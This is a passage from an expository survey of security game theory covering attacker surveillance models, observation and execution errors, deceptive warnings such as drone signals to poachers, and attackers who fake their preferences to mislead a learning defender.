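Banks and colleagues prove that adversarial risk analysis and a Bayesian game give the same answer when the attacker sees the defence before he acts. Each draw corresponds to a type, and the share of draws that produce a type corresponds to its probability. In the two-target game, a defender who gives $r = 1.5$ a probability of 0.05 keeps the even split under either method. In this case, adversarial risk analysis adds a procedure for arriving at the types and their probabilities.

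The methods differ when the attacker can't see the defence. He then has to guess what the defender will do, so she has to guess what he guesses, and so on with no natural end. Banks and colleagues stop when she has no more information to add, and treat the remaining possibilities as equally likely. *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling* (Rios, Rios Insua and Banks, 2009) gives an example in which the defender assigns a probability of 0.8 to an attacker who analyses her problem and 0.2 to one whose reasoning she doesn't know. She forecasts the attacker's behaviour by simulating a thousand attackers, and under that forecast one defence is worth 77 and the other 15.

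This way of forecasting an opponent is older than its name. Kadane and Larkey (1983) argued in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, first published in a journal in 1982, that a player should form probabilities about an opponent's moves just as about anything else. On this view, many of game theory's distinctions, such as the one between zero-sum and other games, seem unimportant. Harsanyi replied in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* that this approach discards the valuable information that the players are rational and expect each other to be rational. He added that game theory can help people form sensible expectations even about opponents who are not fully rational. *Note—Modeling Semirational Competitive Behavior* took a middle position and proposed models in which rational analysis is one of several influences on behaviour.

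Adversarial risk analysis incorporates much of Harsanyi's point, because it builds the forecast by solving the attacker's problem. Aumann and Dreze (2005) raise a more basic objection in *Assessing Strategic Risk*. They argue that the standard construction of subjective probability does not apply to an adversary's choices. That construction infers a person's probabilities from the bets she would accept, but a bet on an opponent's move gives her a new stake in the game, and he may respond to it. They also offer a construction that avoids this difficulty, so the objection concerns the foundations more than the practice.

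Banks and colleagues object to game theory in return, saying that common knowledge is unrealistic when adversaries hide information, that solutions tend to be pessimistic and expensive, and that a game may have several equilibria with no way to choose among them. They concede that none of these objections is decisive. The last two have less force in security games than elsewhere. The standard solution is, if anything, too optimistic about the attacker, and Korzhyk and colleagues prove that equilibrium strategies in security games are interchangeable, so it does not matter if the two sides have different equilibria in mind. The objection about common knowledge is stronger. According to *Insider threat modeling* (2019), methods for Bayesian games without a shared prior exist but are not widely used.

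To forecast the attacker's decision, the defender must assume a form for his utility function and beliefs and put a probability distribution on every unknown in them, as *Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models* (2021) explains. She then has to simulate his decision many times for each defence. Each further level of reasoning about what the other side believes requires another set of judgements, which are increasingly hard for her to make.

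Using such a forecast is also risky when moves are simultaneous. If the defender in the two-target game expects an attack on target 1 with probability 0.6, guarding target 1 earns her 2 on average and guarding target 2 earns 0, so she should always guard target 1. Randomising never raises a player's expected payoff against a fixed forecast. But if the attacker works out or discovers where the guard is, he attacks target 2 and her payoff is −10. A defender who might be observed should therefore forecast his response to each coverage plan rather than to each posting of the guard, which means solving the Bayesian security game again.

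## Representing how much the attacker can observe

A defender who forecasts the attacker's choice also has to estimate how much the attacker knows about her coverage plan. Korzhyk and colleagues cite a terrorist manual showing that attackers take much of their information from public sources. But watching a target in person is slow and risky, and undercover guards are hard to spot, so real attackers probably know less than the standard solution assumes.

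### Full observation or none

If the attacker knows nothing about the plan, the two sides in effect move at the same time. The usual solution is then a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy. In general games, a player may need a different strategy depending on whether her opponent observes it. In Conitzer's small game, which Korzhyk and colleagues also use, the player who chooses up or down should choose each with equal probability if her opponent observes her strategy, and always choose up if he doesn't.

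This dilemma does not arise in many security games, because the defender's Stackelberg strategy is also a Nash strategy if guards may skip any stop on their rounds. Korzhyk and colleagues prove this in two steps. They first show that in any Nash equilibrium of a security game, the defender's plan is a minimax strategy, meaning that it keeps the attacker's best available payoff as low as possible. They do this by replacing the defender's payoffs with the negatives of the attacker's, which makes the game zero-sum. The change affects how often the attacker attacks each target in equilibrium, but not which plans the defender can use in equilibrium, and in a zero-sum game those plans are always minimax.

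Suppose a Stackelberg plan left the attacker with more than this minimum. The defender could switch to a minimax plan and then remove coverage from the targets the attacker liked best under the old plan, until each was worth slightly more to him than the minimum. He would still choose one of those targets, but all of them would have more coverage than before, so she would earn more. The old plan therefore wasn't optimal. The argument works only if guards can skip stops, because the defender has to remove coverage from some targets and not others.

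Dog teams at an airport meet the condition because each covers one terminal, but air marshals don't. A marshal could in principle fly one leg of a tour as an ordinary passenger, but attackers would have to believe that he wouldn't intervene in a hijacking on that leg.

When the condition fails, the defender's Stackelberg and Nash strategies can differ greatly. In one example, a single guard covers either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4, and the attacker never wants to attack 3 or 4. An attack on target 1 gives the defender 10 if it is guarded and 9 if it isn't, while an attack on target 2 gives her −2 or −3. Her Stackelberg strategy puts the guard at targets 3 and 4 half the time to keep target 1 attractive, which gives her 9.5 on average. If the attacker can't observe this strategy, guarding targets 3 and 4 gains her nothing. In the Nash equilibrium, the guard is always at targets 1 and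 2, the attacker chooses target 2, and she gets −2.

Such cases seem to be uncommon. For each of many settings, Korzhyk and colleagues generated 1,000 random games with ten targets. When the attacker could strike only one target and guards couldn't skip stops, the share of games in which the Stackelberg strategy wasn't also a Nash strategy was generally below 6 per cent, and it was zero once there were enough schedules to choose from. The share was much higher when the attacker could strike several targets at once.

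For the remaining cases, they propose giving the attacker a probability $p$ of observing the plan. In Conitzer's game, it is best to play up and down equally if $p$ is above one quarter, and always up if it is below. In the two-target game, the even split remains an equilibrium strategy at every $p$, but its value is $5p$, because an attacker who can't see the plan splits his attacks evenly. *Solving stackelberg games with uncertain observability* (Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr, 2011) describes an algorithm for such games that alternates between a Nash solver and a Stackelberg solver.

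An attacker may also know more than the standard solution assumes. If he sees each day's draw, the defender gains nothing by randomising, because her payoff is then only an average of what fixed plans would give her (*Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks*, 2026). *Security Games with Information Leakage* (2015) considers an attacker who can see in real time whether one particular target has a guard. With two targets and one guard, he can work out the whole assignment, but in larger games he learns much less.

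*Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016) studies an attacker who can tell some of the defender's actions apart but not others, as when he recognises uniformed patrols but not plain-clothes ones. Finding the defender's best strategy is then NP-hard. An experiment with random games suggests that the defender gets most of the value of commitment even if the attacker can distinguish only two groups of actions.

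### Watching for a limited time

Most attackers probably see the defender's deployment on only some days and have to infer how likely each deployment is. *Security Games with Limited Surveillance* (An, Kempe and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of an attacker who drives past an airport's checkpoints on 20 days and strikes a week later.

In their model, the attacker starts with a prior belief about how often the defender uses each of the $|X|$ possible assignments of guards. The prior is a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a set of probabilities, with one parameter $a_i > -1$ for each assignment. If he watches for τ days and sees assignment $i$ on $o_i$ of them, Bayes' rule leads him to believe that its probability is

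$$x'_i = \frac{a_i + o_i + 1}{\sum_j a_j + |X| + \tau}.$$

He then attacks the target with the highest expected payoff under these beliefs. If every $a_i$ is 0, he acts as if he had seen each assignment once before he started observing. Larger values make him learn more slowly. When all the $a_i$ are equal, the rule amounts to applying COBRA's anchoring to the frequencies he saw, with an anchor that weakens as τ grows.

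One might expect longer surveillance to hurt the defender, at least in a zero-sum game, but An and colleagues show that it can help her. In their example, one guard protects two targets, worth 1 and 0.99 to the attacker if unguarded and nothing if guarded. The defender loses whatever he gains, and every $a_i$ is 0. Let $x$ be the coverage of target 1. An attacker who watches for one day attacks whichever target had no guard, so her expected payoff is

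$$-0.99x^2 - (1-x)^2,$$

which is at best about −0.4975. If he watches for two days and sees the guard in a different place each time, he thinks the targets are equally well guarded and attacks target 1, which is worth slightly more. Her expected payoff is now

$$-0.99x^3 - (1-x)^3 - 2x(1-x)^2.$$

The best $x$ is about 0.61, which gives her a payoff of −0.4696. She gains because she knows which target he will attack whenever the two days differ, and can guard it more heavily. But if he actually watches for months, he will learn that target 2 has coverage of only 0.39, and her payoff will fall to −0.60.

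In the original two-target game, which is not zero-sum, limited surveillance matters far more. An attacker with no initial preference attacks whichever target he has seen guarded less often. Under the even split, he is equally likely to attack either target after watching for any odd number of days, so the defender gets 0. She has to move enough coverage to target 2 for him to notice.

| Days of observation (τ) | Best coverage of target 1 | Defender's payoff | Payoff with coverage of 0.49 |
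|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.10 |
| 7 | 0.30 | 2.24 | 0.21 |
| 21 | 0.34 | 2.97 | 0.36 |
| 365 | 0.44 | 4.31 | 1.46 |

Longer surveillance helps the defender here because she wants the attacker to see that target 1 is less guarded. But a shift of one percentage point is too small for him to detect, even if he watches for a year.

In larger games, An and colleagues first work out which target the attacker would choose after every possible record of observations. The defender's strategy affects only how likely each record is, not which target the attacker chooses after seeing it. A program then searches for the defender's strategy with the highest average payoff. The search can get stuck at a strategy that isn't the best, and the number of possible records grows quickly. There are 19,448 with one dog team, eight terminals and ten days of observation.

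The resulting plans beat the standard solution in random games with five targets and on the payoffs that the police used for dog patrols at Los Angeles airport. But the simulated attackers followed the model exactly, and in most of the random games they learned very slowly. Each began as if he had already seen every assignment 11 times, so ten real observations made up less than a sixth of the evidence behind his beliefs. Much of the advantage therefore came from knowing the attacker's mistaken prior. The advantage was smaller when the prior was based on the standard solution of a zero-sum version of the game.

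### Costly and selective surveillance

An attacker may not fix the length of his surveillance in advance. An, Brown and colleagues, in *Security Games with Surveillance Cost and Optimal Timing of Attack Execution* (2013), assume that each observation costs him an amount κ, for example because it delays the attack and he may be caught. After each one, he either attacks or keeps watching. If $o$ is his record so far, the value of his position is

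$$V(o) = \max\Bigl\{W(o),\ \sum_i x'_i\, V(o + i)\Bigr\},$$

where $W(o)$ is what he expects from attacking now, minus the cost of watching so far, and $o + i$ is the record after he sees assignment $i$ once more.

Each new observation changes his beliefs less than the last, but the cost stays the same, so he must eventually stop. If $M$ is the largest gap between his reward and his penalty at any target, he will certainly attack once the number of observations exceeds

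$$\frac{M}{\kappa} - \sum_i a_i - |X| - 1.$$

This limit lets a computer solve the problem by working backwards from the longest possible record, but it can be far higher than the number of observations the attacker should make. In the two-target game with κ = 0.1 and every $a_i$ equal to 0, the limit is 18 observations, but the attacker does best to attack after one. If κ is 0.045, he watches for two days, attacks if the guard was in the same place both times, and otherwise watches for a third day. He chooses the same target as if he had always watched for three days, because a third observation can't change his choice after two matching ones.

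The stopping rule does matter in larger games. In 20 random games with five targets, plans that allowed for it earned more than plans for a fixed τ, which in turn earned more than the standard solution. The simulated attackers again behaved as the best plans assumed. The ranking held when the defender overestimated the cost of observation. An and colleagues didn't test underestimates because the calculations took too long when that cost was low. Their fastest approximate method handled 28 assignments, which is enough for two guards at eight targets but far fewer than an airline would need.

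These models also assume that each observation reveals the whole assignment. In *Security Games with Partial Surveillance* (Zhang and Luo, 2014), the attacker watches only some targets, which he chooses based on their appeal and the cost of observing them. He learns the coverage of each target he watches, but only the total coverage of the rest. As he watches more targets, the defender's payoff approaches its value in the standard solution. This model suits attackers who can easily walk through a public terminal but not a restricted cargo area.

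### Errors in observation and execution

A defender who does not know how the attacker forms his beliefs may still be able to put a bound on how wrong they could be. Yin and colleagues' method for this case, RECON (Risk-averse Execution Considering Observational Noise), uses two bounds for each target. The first bound is on how far actual coverage may differ from planned coverage, because guards get called away or extra ones turn up. The second is on how far the coverage the attacker perceives may differ from actual coverage.

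For a given plan, RECON computes the highest and lowest payoffs the attacker could believe each target offers. He might attack a target if its highest believed payoff is at least as large as the lowest believed payoff of every other target. The defender's worst case is the lowest payoff she could get at any such target, assuming actual coverage there is as low as the execution limit allows. RECON chooses the plan with the best worst case.

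In the two-target game with perfect execution and observation errors of up to 0.1, the attacker might think target 1 has 0.1 more coverage than it does and target 2 has 0.1 less. To be sure he prefers target 1, the defender needs a gap in coverage of slightly more than 0.2. She therefore covers target 1 with probability just under 0.4 and target 2 with probability just over 0.6, which guarantees her a payoff of about 4.

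Execution errors hurt the defender more than observation errors of the same size. If the attacker sees perfectly but actual coverage can be off by 0.1, the defender needs the same gap, but target 1 may have coverage of only 0.3, so she can secure only 3. If both kinds of error are possible, she has to plan coverage of only 0.3 at target 1, but actual coverage may be 0.2, so she secures 2.

Yin and colleagues tested RECON on random games with up to 80 targets and one guard for every five targets. With 80 targets and both limits at 0.1, RECON's average worst-case payoff was −0.7, compared with −4.1 for the maximin strategy and −8.0 for the standard solution. RECON was bound to come first because it maximises worst-case payoff, which is how they compared the methods. The standard solution's sensitivity to small errors is more informative. With both limits at only 0.01, its payoff fell from 2.9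 without errors to −7.0 in the worst case.

The guarantee holds only if the attacker's errors stay within the assumed limits. An attacker who estimates coverage of about one half from 96 days of observation will be off by more than 0.1 about one time in twenty. If he watches for only three weeks, larger errors are common, and the plan meant to secure 4 in the two-target game yields about 2.6 on average.

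### When the defender can ignore limited surveillance

All of these methods need extra assumptions and computation. Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia, in *Lazy Defenders Are Almost Optimal Against Diligent Attackers* (2014), ask how much a defender would lose by skipping them and using the standard solution. Their attacker watches for τ days and takes the frequencies he sees as the true odds. In a zero-sum game with payoffs between −1 and 1, the defender loses at most an amount of order

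$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(md\tau)}{\tau}}$$

compared with the best plan for that τ. Here $m$ is the number of guards and $d$ is the largest number of targets that one guard can cover at once (in earlier sections, $d$ was the shift in coverage). The total number of targets doesn't matter.

In a zero-sum game, the standard solution is also a maximin strategy, so it guarantees the defender its value $v$ whatever the attacker believes. The defender can do much worse with it than with a plan made for τ observations only if that plan earns much more than $v$.

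Suppose she uses such a plan and the attacker chooses a target whose true coverage is at most ε higher than the coverage he saw. If the frequencies he saw had been her real strategy, his choice would have been a best response, and she would have earned at most $v$. The extra coverage adds at most 2ε, so she earns at most $v + 2ε$.

The last step is to show that the attacker seldom underestimates coverage by more than ε. For any one target, the chance of this is at most $e^{-2\varepsilon^2\tau}$ by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error. The proof only needs to consider the $md\tau + 1$ most valuable targets. In τ days the attacker can see guards at no more than $md\tau$ different targets, so at least one of these will have looked unguarded every time, and he will prefer it to any less valuable target. Adding up the bounds for these targets and choosing a suitable ε gives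 the result.

The limit falls slowly as the attacker watches for longer. With the constants from the proof, the limit on the loss for a single dog team that covers one terminal at a time is 0.88 if the attacker watches for 20 days and 0.26 if he watches for a year. The true loss can be much smaller, as in the example with targets worth 1 and 0.99, where it was 0.028 after two days. Blum and colleagues also show that no general limit could shrink faster than $1/\sqrt{\tau}$.

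They consider the zero-sum assumption mild because two deployed systems, PROTECT for the US Coast Guard and TRUSTS for fare inspection, use zero-sum payoffs. The earlier airport and air-marshal programs did not. Using zero-sum payoffs in the model doesn't extend the guarantee to a real attacker whose interests aren't the opposite of the defender's.

Their own counterexample is essentially the two-target game with the defender's payoffs divided by ten. Under the standard solution she earns 0 for every odd τ, but with slightly less coverage at target 1 she earns nearly one half once the attacker has watched for long enough, so her loss from using the standard solution does not converge to zero as τ grows.

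Muthukumar and Sahai (2019), in *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation*, show that this problem is common. They prove that a leader's loss from limited observation doesn't disappear as the number of observations grows if she has two actions, her best commitment is mixed, and her payoff jumps at that commitment. Zero-sum games have no such jump. In Bulinski and colleagues' terms, the equilibria of zero-sum games are always stable.

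The defender can again fix this with a small shift in the plan, sized to the number of observations, $\tau$. Muthukumar and Sahai prove that the shortfall then shrinks at roughly the rate $1/\sqrt{\tau}$, provided the follower has enough observations to learn something useful. The most that any plan could gain over the standard solution's value by exploiting the follower's ignorance shrinks at least as fast. A defender who faces long surveillance therefore has little reason to look for anything more elaborate than a small shift. In random security games with five targets, the shifted plans did much better on average than the standard solution, even after very many observations.

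### Choosing a model and checking the estimate of τ

If the game is zero-sum, the defender can keep the standard solution, because an attacker who sees less than she assumed can't make her worse off. In other games she needs to shift coverage, and the best method depends on what she knows. RECON is suitable if she can bound the attacker's errors but doesn't know how he learns. A model with a fixed τ is better if she has intelligence about how long attackers usually watch. The stopping model is worth using only if the game is small and she can estimate the attacker's surveillance cost.

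Almost all the evidence for these methods comes from simulated attackers. Pita and colleagues (2010) did test COBRA on 218 people, who played 2,960 games under four levels of observability. The version with both a margin and anchoring earned significantly more than existing methods, but those results don't show whether people learn from a series of observations as Bayes' rule requires.

The defender will rarely know τ exactly. To measure the effect of a wrong estimate, An and colleagues (2012) computed plans for one τ and tested them against attackers who used another. Payoffs ran from −100 to 100, and the table gives the average loss compared with a correct estimate.

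| True τ | Plan for τ = 1 | Plan for τ = 5 | Plan for τ = 10 | Standard solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 11.6 | 21.3 | 49.3 |
| 5 | 23.4 | 0 | 8.2 | 35.9 |
| 10 | 41.0 | 21.7 | 0 | 26.2 |

Underestimating τ hurt the defender more than overestimating it by the same amount. A large underestimate was worse than ignoring the problem. When the attacker made ten observations, planning for one led to a loss of 41.0, compared with 26.2 for the standard solution. These attackers were the slow learners described above, so the exact figures won't carry over to others, but a defender who is unsure should probably guess high.

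With enough attacks, the defender can detect a wrong estimate of how long attackers watch by checking how often each target is attacked. In the two-target game, the best plan for three weeks of observation covers target 1 with probability 0.34, and the defender should expect 6 per cent of attacks to fall on target 2. If attackers watch for only a week, 18 per cent of attacks will fall there, and she earns 2.15 instead of the 2.97 she expected. If they watch for a year, almost none will, and she earns 3.40, which is more than she expected but less than the 4.31 she could earn with a different plan.

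An excess of attacks on target 2 may mean that the attackers watched too briefly or that they are careless. Earlier, 70 attacks on target 1 and 30 on target 2, with coverage of 0.4 and 0.6, gave an estimate of λ = 2.1. A perfectly rational attacker who watches for a week would attack target 1 about 71 per cent of the time, which fits the same record just as well. If the defender lowered coverage of target 1 to 0.3, the carelessness model would predict 84 per cent of attacks on target 1 and the one-week model 87 per cent, so she would need several hundred attacks to tell the models apart. She doesn't have to in this game, because the best plan under either model is to guard target 1 on about 30 per cent of days.

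## When either side hides or fakes information

An attacker who watches for only a few days has incomplete information, but either player can also deliberately withhold or fake information. The defender can hide her plan or post false warnings, and an attacker who knows that the defender learns from his attacks can choose them to mislead her.

### Secrecy or open commitment

In the two-target game, the defender gets 5 from the even split if the attacker sees it, but 0 if she hides it from a rational attacker who knows her payoffs. In a zero-sum game, secrecy would make no difference. More generally, a defender who can commit openly never does worse than in a Nash equilibrium, so hiding the plan helps only if the attacker guesses it wrongly.

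Suppose the attacker assumes that the defender always guards target 2, where she has most to lose, and so he attacks target 1. She can then keep the guard there and earn 10, twice what open commitment gives her. But this works only until attackers hear of the first arrest and switch to target 2.

She may also want to hide how many guards she has. Suppose the attacker can stay at home, which gives both sides 0, and a second guard secretly covers whichever target the first one leaves open. The attacker sees the nudged plan, expects 0.02 at target 1, and attacks it. He is caught, and the defender earns 10. If she reveals the second guard, he stays at home. She therefore gains from hiding guards where a capture is worth more to her than deterrence. At target 2 both are worth 0, so she gains nothing by hiding them. Even at target 1, he stays at home as soon as he thinks there is a 2 per cent chance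 of a second guard.

### How often can a warning be a bluff?

A defender can also reveal part of her information at the last moment. *Learning to Signal in the Goldilocks Zone* (Cooney, Wang and colleagues) gives the example of a road sign that announces speed checks ahead. Drivers learn to ignore the sign if the police put it up every day and seldom check, but if the police sometimes check, they can also bluff some of the time. Haifeng Xu and colleagues had already worked out how often to bluff against a perfectly rational attacker, who picks a target, sees a warning or no warning, and then attacks or withdraws. If the attacker withdraws, both sides get a payoff of 0.

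Suppose the attacker has picked target 2 of the two-target game, where the guard is present on 40 days out of 100. The defender warns him on all 40 of those days and bluffs on $b$ of the other 60. If he attacks whenever he sees a warning, he loses 1 point on 40 days and wins 1 point on $b$ days, so he has no reason to attack after a warning as long as $b$ is at most 40. If the defender bluffs on 40 days, 20 days have no warning. On those days the attacker knows the target is open and attacks.

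| | Attacks per 100 days | Attacker's average payoff | Defender's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warnings | 100 | 0.2 | −6 |
| Truthful warnings only | 60 | 0.6 | −6 |
| Warnings with 40 bluffs | 20 | 0.2 | −2 |

Truthful warnings help only the attacker, who avoids every capture. The bluffs remove that gain and cut the defender's losses by two-thirds.

For a target with coverage $c$, the same reasoning gives the largest share of unguarded days on which she can bluff:

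$$\frac{-c\,P_a}{(1-c)\,R_a}.$$

If this value is more than 1, the attacker should expect to lose by attacking even without a warning. The defender can bluff less when the attacker's penalty is milder or the prize is larger.

The defender has to stick to this rate. On any morning without a guard she would like to put up the warning, but if she always did, it would appear every day. The attacker would then learn nothing from it and would attack every day.

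Warnings can also backfire. At target 1 a capture earns the defender 10, so a truthful warning there would drive away the attackers she most wants to catch. Even the best warnings at target 2 leave her with −2, whereas the even split without warnings earns her 5. Warnings help when the attacker is heading for a target where she would rather have no attack.

### Drones that miss poachers, and lights that poachers miss

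The calculation assumes that the defender knows when she is bluffing and that the attacker sees every warning. Neither assumption holds for the drones that search for poachers at night in South Africa. Bondi, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *To Signal or Not To Signal*, worked with the drone operator Air Shepherd on software that looks for people in thermal video. A drone can call a nearby ranger and switch on its lights as a warning, but it can't arrest anyone. The software may miss a poacher, and trees may stop a poacher from seeing the lights.

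In one example, a defender has one ranger and two drones to protect a central target and three outer ones next to it. A successful attack gives the poacher 2 and the defender −5, while a capture gives the poacher −1 and the defender 0. If the drones never miss, the ranger waits in the centre while the drones watch two outer targets, and walks to the third if no alarm comes. The poacher then cannot gain by attacking any target. But if the drones miss half of all poachers and the defender keeps this plan, the poacher goes to a target with a drone and succeeds half the time, which gives the defender −2.5 on average.

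In the plan that allows for misses, the ranger sometimes checks a target with a drone even without an alarm, and the drones sometimes light up when they have detected nobody. At one outer target, the ranger would catch the poacher on 11 visits out of 18. His gain from success is twice his loss from capture, so she can bluff half as often as she would catch him, or on 5.5 visits out of 18. That leaves 1.5 visits on which he sees no lights and succeeds, and her expected payoff is about −0.42. The bluff works because only she knows that the drone has detected nobody.

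Missed signals need a different correction. A defender who ignores them expects the poacher to attack when a drone's lights are off and flee when they are on. But if he often mistakes lights on for lights off, he will also attack when they are on. Bondi and colleagues prove that the defender's loss from ignoring missed signals can be arbitrarily large if a successful attack on the target is harmful enough to her. In their example, she corrects for this by making the poacher wary of any drone he sees. A drone that looks dark to him may have its lights on, so a ranger may be close behind it.

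In random games with ten targets, one ranger and three drones, raising the share of missed poachers from 0 to 90 per cent reduced the defender's payoff by 12 per cent if she planned for the misses and by 210 per cent if she ignored them. Missed signals reduced it less, by 1 and 18 per cent respectively. In a simulation of a real park, where the drones missed 30 per cent of poachers, a defender who ignored the misses did worse than one with no drones. Poachers sought out the targets with drones because those targets were less protected than she thought.

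The quality of the drones also affects what a park should buy. At a miss rate of 30 per cent, an extra drone was worth more than an extra ranger, though the evidence was borderline. At 80 per cent, the ranger was clearly worth more. An error of 10 or 20 percentage points in the estimated miss rate typically changed the defender's payoff by only 5 or 6 per cent, so a rough field test of the drones should be enough. These results assume that poachers know the plan, including the rate of bluffing, and respond to it perfectly.

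### Do people obey the warnings?

*Towards a Cognitive Theory of Cyber Deception* (Cranford, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) tested bluffs on 290 online workers. Each played an employee trying to steal data from one of six computers while two security analysts each monitored one. The screen showed every computer's reward, its penalty and the chance that an analyst was monitoring it. After choosing a computer, the player might see a warning and could then attack or withdraw. Everyone made 100 choices and earned a dollar plus two cents a point.

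The warnings followed the formula above. For a computer with a reward of 8, a penalty of −5 and a 51 per cent chance of monitoring, the program showed a false warning 65 per cent of the time when no analyst was present. Across all computers, this rate was about half, so warnings appeared on two-thirds of choices. Players who obeyed every warning and otherwise attacked would attack 33 per cent of the time.

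They attacked 79 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent without any warnings, so the warnings deterred some attacks, but far fewer than predicted. A third group, who also saw how often each computer's warnings were false, attacked 81 per cent of the time. If players always attacked when there was no warning, they must have ignored about 70 per cent of the warnings they saw.

This is weaker evidence of irrationality than it looks. The scheme uses as many bluffs as the limit allows, so attacking after a warning is worth exactly 0 on average, the same as withdrawing. The prediction of 33 per cent assumes that attackers break ties in the defender's favour, which the players had no reason to do. Slightly fewer bluffs would have given them a reason to withdraw, but in the example with 40 guarded days, cutting the bluffs from 40 to 39 makes an attack after a warning worth only −0.01, a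 difference few people would notice.

Cranford and colleagues explain the behaviour with a model of memory. A simulated player recalls earlier choices that resemble the present one, gives more weight to recent ones, and attacks if the remembered outcomes average more than 0. The player also stores its expectations alongside real outcomes, so a player who expects warnings to be false keeps expecting that. The model closely reproduced the observed rate of attack.

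Cooney and colleagues tried to get attackers to heed warnings more often by issuing fewer of them. The defender warns on only a fraction $f$ of guarded days and cuts the bluffs in proportion. The share of false warnings stays the same, but the absence of a warning no longer proves that a target is open. Against a perfectly rational attacker, this change can only hurt the defender. If $f$ is 0.75 for the earlier target with 40 guarded days, she warns on 30 guarded and 30 unguarded days. A rational attacker strikes on the other 40 days, 10 of which are guarded, and her average payoff falls from −2 to −3.

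Against human players in the same computer game, setting $f$ at 0.75 for every target gave the defender a significantly higher payoff over the four rounds than the original scheme. Two schemes that used a different $f$ for each target did better still. Cooney and colleagues computed these from a decision tree and a neural network, both trained on 17,786 earlier responses to warnings. The neural network scheme kept warnings frequent at low-risk targets with small prizes and cut them by up to half at risky, tempting ones. Another scheme adjusted only the share of bluffs. It ended up warning more often, and players attacked more than under the original scheme.

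The defender cannot cut warnings very far, because players who saw no warning attacked more than 96 per cent of the time. Players also obeyed warnings more often as the game went on and they experienced the penalties. The best schemes therefore warned sparingly in the early rounds and more often in the last ones. An agency that puts up too many signs in the first month may make them less effective later.

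Cranford, Ou and colleagues (2023) designed a scheme called Confusion Signaling for defenders whose real-time information is uncertain. Rahman and colleagues apply quantal response to deceptive defences for computer networks.

### An attacker who pretends to want something else

The learning methods described earlier assume that the attacker responds honestly to each plan the defender tries. An attacker who knows that the defender is learning can instead respond as someone with different preferences would, which researchers call imitative deception.

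Suppose the defender in the two-target game doesn't know $r$, the attacker's reward for a success at target 2. Its true value is 1, but the attacker acts as if it were 9, attacking target 2 whenever its coverage is below 5/6. The defender therefore covers target 2 with probability 5/6. He then attacks target 1, as she expects from an attacker with $r = 9$, so his behaviour never contradicts the pretence. Her payoff is 1.67 instead of 5, and his is 0.67 instead of 0.

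The attacker can do even better by acting as if his payoffs were the exact opposite of the defender's. She then keeps the guard at target 2 all the time, and he attacks target 1 unopposed. He gets 1, the most he can get at any target, and she gets 0.

*Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) proves that this holds in security games generally. If the attacker can imitate any preferences, an optimal lie leads the defender to her maximin strategy. She could have computed that strategy without learning anything about him, so the learning is wasted. *Imitative Attacker Deception in Stackelberg Security Games* (Nguyen and Xu, 2019) reaches the same result. The lie can take away the gains she hoped for from learning, but it can't push her below her maximin value. In a zero-sum game the attacker has nothing to gain by lying.

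The attacker can't bring about every defence plan he might want by lying. In an example from Nguyen and Xu, one guard protects three targets, and an honest attacker faces coverage of one third at each. By lying, he moves all the coverage away from target 3 and raises his payoff from 1/3 to 1. He would rather leave target 1 unguarded, because success there is worth 2, but no lie can achieve this. The defender has more to lose at target 1 than elsewhere, so if she expected an attack there, she would always gain by moving the guard back.

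They also simulated attackers who could misstate each payoff by only a limited amount. The defender's losses were still significant, and they grew when the limit rose from one point to two or when the attacker could lie about more targets. A defender who knows firm bounds on each payoff is therefore partly protected. If she knows that $r$ is at most 1.5, the attacker in the two-target game can't credibly claim a higher value, and she still earns 4.44.

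*Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) raised the problem of follower deception for leaders and followers in general. In *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020) show that a follower can always compute fake payoffs that are at least nearly optimal.

### Pretending to be careless

A defender who knows the attackers' payoffs still has to estimate how rational they are, and an attacker can distort that estimate too. *Partial Adversarial Behavior Deception in Security Games* (Nguyen, Sinha and He, 2020) studies a rational attacker who hides among careless ones. The defender can't tell which attacker made which attack, as is common with poaching, so she fits a single rationality parameter, λ, to all the attacks and plans for that value.

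Suppose the defender covers target 1 with probability 0.4 and records 100 attacks. Careless attackers with λ = 5 make 80 of them, about 70 on target 1 and 10 on target 2. The rational attacker makes the other 20, always attacking target 1 if he is honest, or attacking target 2 if he wants to look careless.

| | Honest | Deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded attacks on targets 1 and 2 | 90 and 10 | 70 and 30 |
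| Fitted λ | 5.5 | 2.1 |
| New coverage of target 1 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Rational attacker's later payoff | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| Defender's later average payoff | 3.29 | 2.94 |

With a low λ, the defender moves more coverage to target 2 in case the attacker makes a mistake, which leaves target 1 more exposed to an attacker who makes none.

In simulated games with 40 targets, Nguyen, Sinha and He found that one such attacker could make the fitted λ very small. As his share of the attacks grew, he gained more and the defender lost more. He was also more effective when the other attackers were nearly random, because their choices did less to raise the estimate. The study describes no defence against him.

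### What the defender can do about it

Gan and colleagues point out that attackers can't manipulate a defender who plans with payoff intervals or fixed probabilities over attacker types, because that defender doesn't learn from attacks. However, the resulting plans are weaker than one based on accurate information.

Gan and colleagues propose that the defender keep learning about the attacker but stop playing the plan that looks best given what she has learnt. In their example, two targets are equally important to the defender, while the attacker gets 3 for a success at target A and 1 at target B. An honest attacker faces coverage of 3/4 at A and 1/4 at B and earns 3/4. If he pretends to value both targets at 1, she splits coverage evenly, and he earns 3/2 by attacking A. She can prevent this by lowering coverage of B to 0.49 whenever he appears to value the targets equally. An attacker who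 really valued them equally would then attack B, so one who is pretending must do the same to avoid exposing himself. He would earn only about 1/2 there, less than the 3/4 he would earn by being honest.

The defender loses little from this small change there because she doesn't care which target the attacker chooses. She loses equally little in the two-target game if he pretends that his preferences are the exact opposite of hers. When she moves one percentage point of coverage from target 2 to target 1, she loses only 0.1 against a real opponent of that kind, and the impostor has to attack a target with 99 per cent coverage.

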